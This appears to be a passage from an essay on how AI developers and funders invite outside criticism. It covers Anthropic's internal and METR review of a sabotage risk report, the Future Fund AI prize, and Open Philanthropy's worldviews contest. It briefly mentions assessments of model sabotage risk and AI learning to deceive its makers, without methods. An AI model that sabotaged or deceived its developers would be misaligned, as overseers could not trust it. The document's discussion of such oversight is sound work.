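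The reviewers on Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team know far more than most critics. Anthropic let them read the passages it removed from the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. But they work for the company they are reviewing, and it makes the final decisions on both the risk assessment and what the public sees. As a partial safeguard, METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review (METR, 2025) and saw a draft again for Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), so an outsider could notice if the company softened its reviewers' criticism.

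*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* calls the conclusion unsurprising but the precedent important, because no developer had published anything so close to a full safety argument for a model. The pilot was an easy test of the reviewers' independence. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so a harsh review wouldn't have delayed a release. Their independence would be better tested by a review in which their objections could cost the company months of sales.

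### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. It stated its probabilities and how far an entry had to move them to win.

| Claim | Future Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
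| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The thresholds made it harder for the fund to praise a criticism and then ignore it. If the fund trusted its own estimate, it should also have expected to pay sceptics more often than alarmists, though few entrants may have noticed this. If the entries could only leave the 15% alone or move it to 7% or 35%, a rise would be two and a half times as large as a fall, so a fall had to be two and a half times as likely for the expected estimate to stay at 15%.

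The fund acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake, so it arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. But the panel couldn't make the fund change its probabilities or its grants. The fund also planned to rely partly on people it trusted when deciding which entries to take seriously, so an outsider's argument might never have reached the judges.

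Nobody found out whether the design worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had written the announcement, told entrants that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, partly so that work people had begun for the Future Fund wouldn't be wasted. It offered $225,000 for six essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI. An essay could succeed by changing a judge's estimate, clarifying a concept, or identifying a crux.

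The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the two first prizes of $50,000 went to sceptical essays. One argued that interest rates showed financial markets weren't expecting powerful AI within 30 years. The other argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun our methods of controlling it. The four other winners included an essay that put the chance that AI will by default learn to deceive its makers at below 1%. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

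A reader asked how far the contest had changed the funder's mind. Schukraft, who organised it, replied that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a particular judge's estimate. The announcement gave no probabilities from before or after the contest.

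Open Philanthropy did not punish its critics. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, which shows that an unwelcome finding doesn't have to end a critic's relationship with a funder. But grants that large also give a critic a reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

### Why judges may reward harmless criticism

Judges reward the arguments they think are good, so a contest about their own central belief leaves the decision to the people whose bias it is supposed to correct. Judges can also praise an essay for its clarity without accepting its conclusion, and Schukraft says they sometimes did. Clarity is a sensible thing to reward, but rewarding it requires nothing of the funder beyond the prize money.

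Entrants also have a reason to keep their criticism narrow. Someone who wants $50,000, and perhaps a grant later, may do better by correcting one step in the funder's reasoning than by arguing that its whole AI programme is a mistake. This was more likely because many entrants already took part in the online forums where the funder's staff discussed AI. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about science, where red teams can catch errors early but may leave a bias in place if the critics share it.

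However, the essays may have given the judges little reason to change their views. The judges had worked on AI for years and had probably seen most of the arguments before. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so an essay that persuaded the judges to expect AGI much later might have misled them.

Several readers also thought the judges had been too generous. Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, was puzzled that the essay won. Barnett said it was useful because it tested a precise prediction, but it had moved him less than the fact that investors rarely talked about explosive growth. Others criticized the statistics in another essay, which combined many people's estimates of each step towards catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla thought its main error was treating the steps as independent, since a person who gives one step a high probability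 often does the same for the next.

Mowshowitz hadn't thought of entering his rebuttal in the contest. He complained that readers couldn't tell which of the winners' arguments the judges had accepted, and he expected most of the effort to be wasted as a result.

### Conditions for useful criticism

The experiments support using critics who believe what they say, and Team B shows the danger of choosing them all from one side. A company could ask its staff for anonymous estimates, then invite volunteers from both ends of the range to review the risk report. If reviewers who thought the company too alarmed and reviewers who thought it too relaxed found the same flaw in the argument, readers could be fairly sure the flaw was real.

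Critics also need access to the evidence. The 1976 exercise went wrong in other ways, but the outsiders saw the same secret data as the government's analysts, and the technical teams used it well. Entrants in an open contest can find bad inferences in published arguments but not tests that a company ran without disclosing them.

The case for protecting critics' careers rests more on common sense than on experiments. A reviewer who owns company shares, as Petra does, has the same stake as the people she criticises. The company could pay reviewers in cash, appoint them for a fixed term, and guarantee them another job afterwards. Someone outside the teams that build and sell the models should set their pay.

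Whoever commissions the criticism should have to answer each objection and say whether the criticism changed their estimate. Open Philanthropy's judges could have written down their probabilities before reading the entries and published them alongside their new ones afterward. This would have taken almost no effort, and everyone would know how much, if at all, the entries competing for $300,000 in prizes had changed the judges' estimates.
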